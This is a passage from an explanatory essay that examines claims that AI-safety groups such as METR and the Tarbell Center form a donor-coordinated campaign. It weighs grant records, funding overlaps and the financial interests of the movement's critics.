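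METR has published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. METR later found, shortly before Anthropic sold shares, that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

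But Mowshowitz notes that when METR reviewed Anthropic's next risk report, it questioned the method and still agreed that the risk was low. An organization that needed to keep people afraid would have had little reason to agree. Bass's theory would explain a harsh review as spreading alarm and a mild one as protecting the share price, so no review METR could write would be evidence against it.

### The Tarbell Center's grants

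The Tarbell Center pays journalists to cover AI and publishes Transformer. Coefficient's support for the center is public. Protos found two grants worth $3.7 million in Coefficient's archive, and Fox News counted more than $4.7 million. The center acknowledges that, as of 2025, Coefficient had supplied most of its funding. Other large donors include Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

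In October 2026 the center announced a $10 million program for newsrooms. The first grants were $250,000 for an NPR reporting team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a podcast made with NPR. The center also places fellows at outlets such as CNBC and the Los Angeles Times. Bass wrote that the center itself publishes "AI Doom articles" in such outlets, but the outlets' editors decide what to publish.

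His later threads concern Nvidia's Jensen Huang, a prominent critic of AI-risk warnings, who resigned in November 2026 over a scandal about his private life and soon returned. Freedom Bunker reports that five of the podcast's first 11 episodes covered the story, and that Transformer's editor called for Huang's resignation three days before he resigned. Bass also counted 16 pieces from seven outlets with Tarbell fellows, a little over two per outlet on a scandal at one of the world's most important companies. To show influence, he would have to compare these outlets with similar ones that have no fellows.

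Freedom Bunker, which is sympathetic to Bass, concedes that no grant record connects money to a particular article or episode and that the New York Times broke the story. The Tarbell Center says its donors have no editorial control. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* forbids staff to own individual stocks in companies they cover and bars reporters from covering a company where their spouse works, but it does not require them to disclose friendships.

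Donors can still influence the selection of topics, even if they never edit an article. A grant for reporting on AI produces more reporting on AI, and a newsroom that wants another grant may choose subjects it expects the donor to find important. This worry is reasonable, and outlets could ease it by naming the funder in every article the grant supports, as The Dispatch does for its Tarbell fellow.

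### The Stanford Review's connections

Many of the connections that The Stanford Review cites as evidence for its theory of a planned campaign are real. Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight AI Standards, used to be a director at Longview. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face break-in, used to work at Coefficient.

Other connections are weak. The article counts Guidelight leader Steven Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to EA, but that institute exists to promote technological progress. It also connects Adler with Anthropic through his gift to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC in Public First's network, on the grounds that Anthropic is the network's primary funder. But Anthropic had supplied less than a quarter of the network's money by the end of June, and none of Anthropic's contribution was for elections.

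Shared funders are also poor evidence of a plan when one funder is so large. If a donor funded 70% of the organizations in a field, about half of all pairs of organizations would share that donor ($0.7^2=0.49$), even if none of them had ever spoken to each other. The funding records therefore support selection, which needs no secret coordination, at least as well as they support a plot.

### The critics' own investments

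The movement's opponents also have financial interests, many of them more direct than Moskovitz's. Marc Andreessen's firm, an investor in OpenAI, is a main funder of Leading the Future. Transformer names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway among the donors to the group's affiliates. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a separate entity. If light regulation makes AI companies more valuable, investors like these would profit personally, whereas any gain on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares goes to his foundation.

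Huang's foundation is the closest parallel to Good Ventures. According to Observer, he and his wife, Lori, started it in 2007 with Nvidia shares worth about $12.6 million, and it had $9.1 billion by the end of 2024. About two-thirds of its grants that year went to a donor-advised fund, an account whose public filings do not show where the couple's money goes. The Huangs have also given scientists $108.3 million of computing capacity, bought from a company in which Nvidia is a major investor.

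By Bass's reasoning, those scientists belong to an "Nvidia Network" and nobody should trust what they say about AI. Dismissing them would be unfair without evidence that the gifts had changed their work, and the same standard should apply to METR and to reporters with Tarbell grants. The two sides also share some sources of money. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, invests in AI companies, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation he and his wife created, is one of METR's donors.
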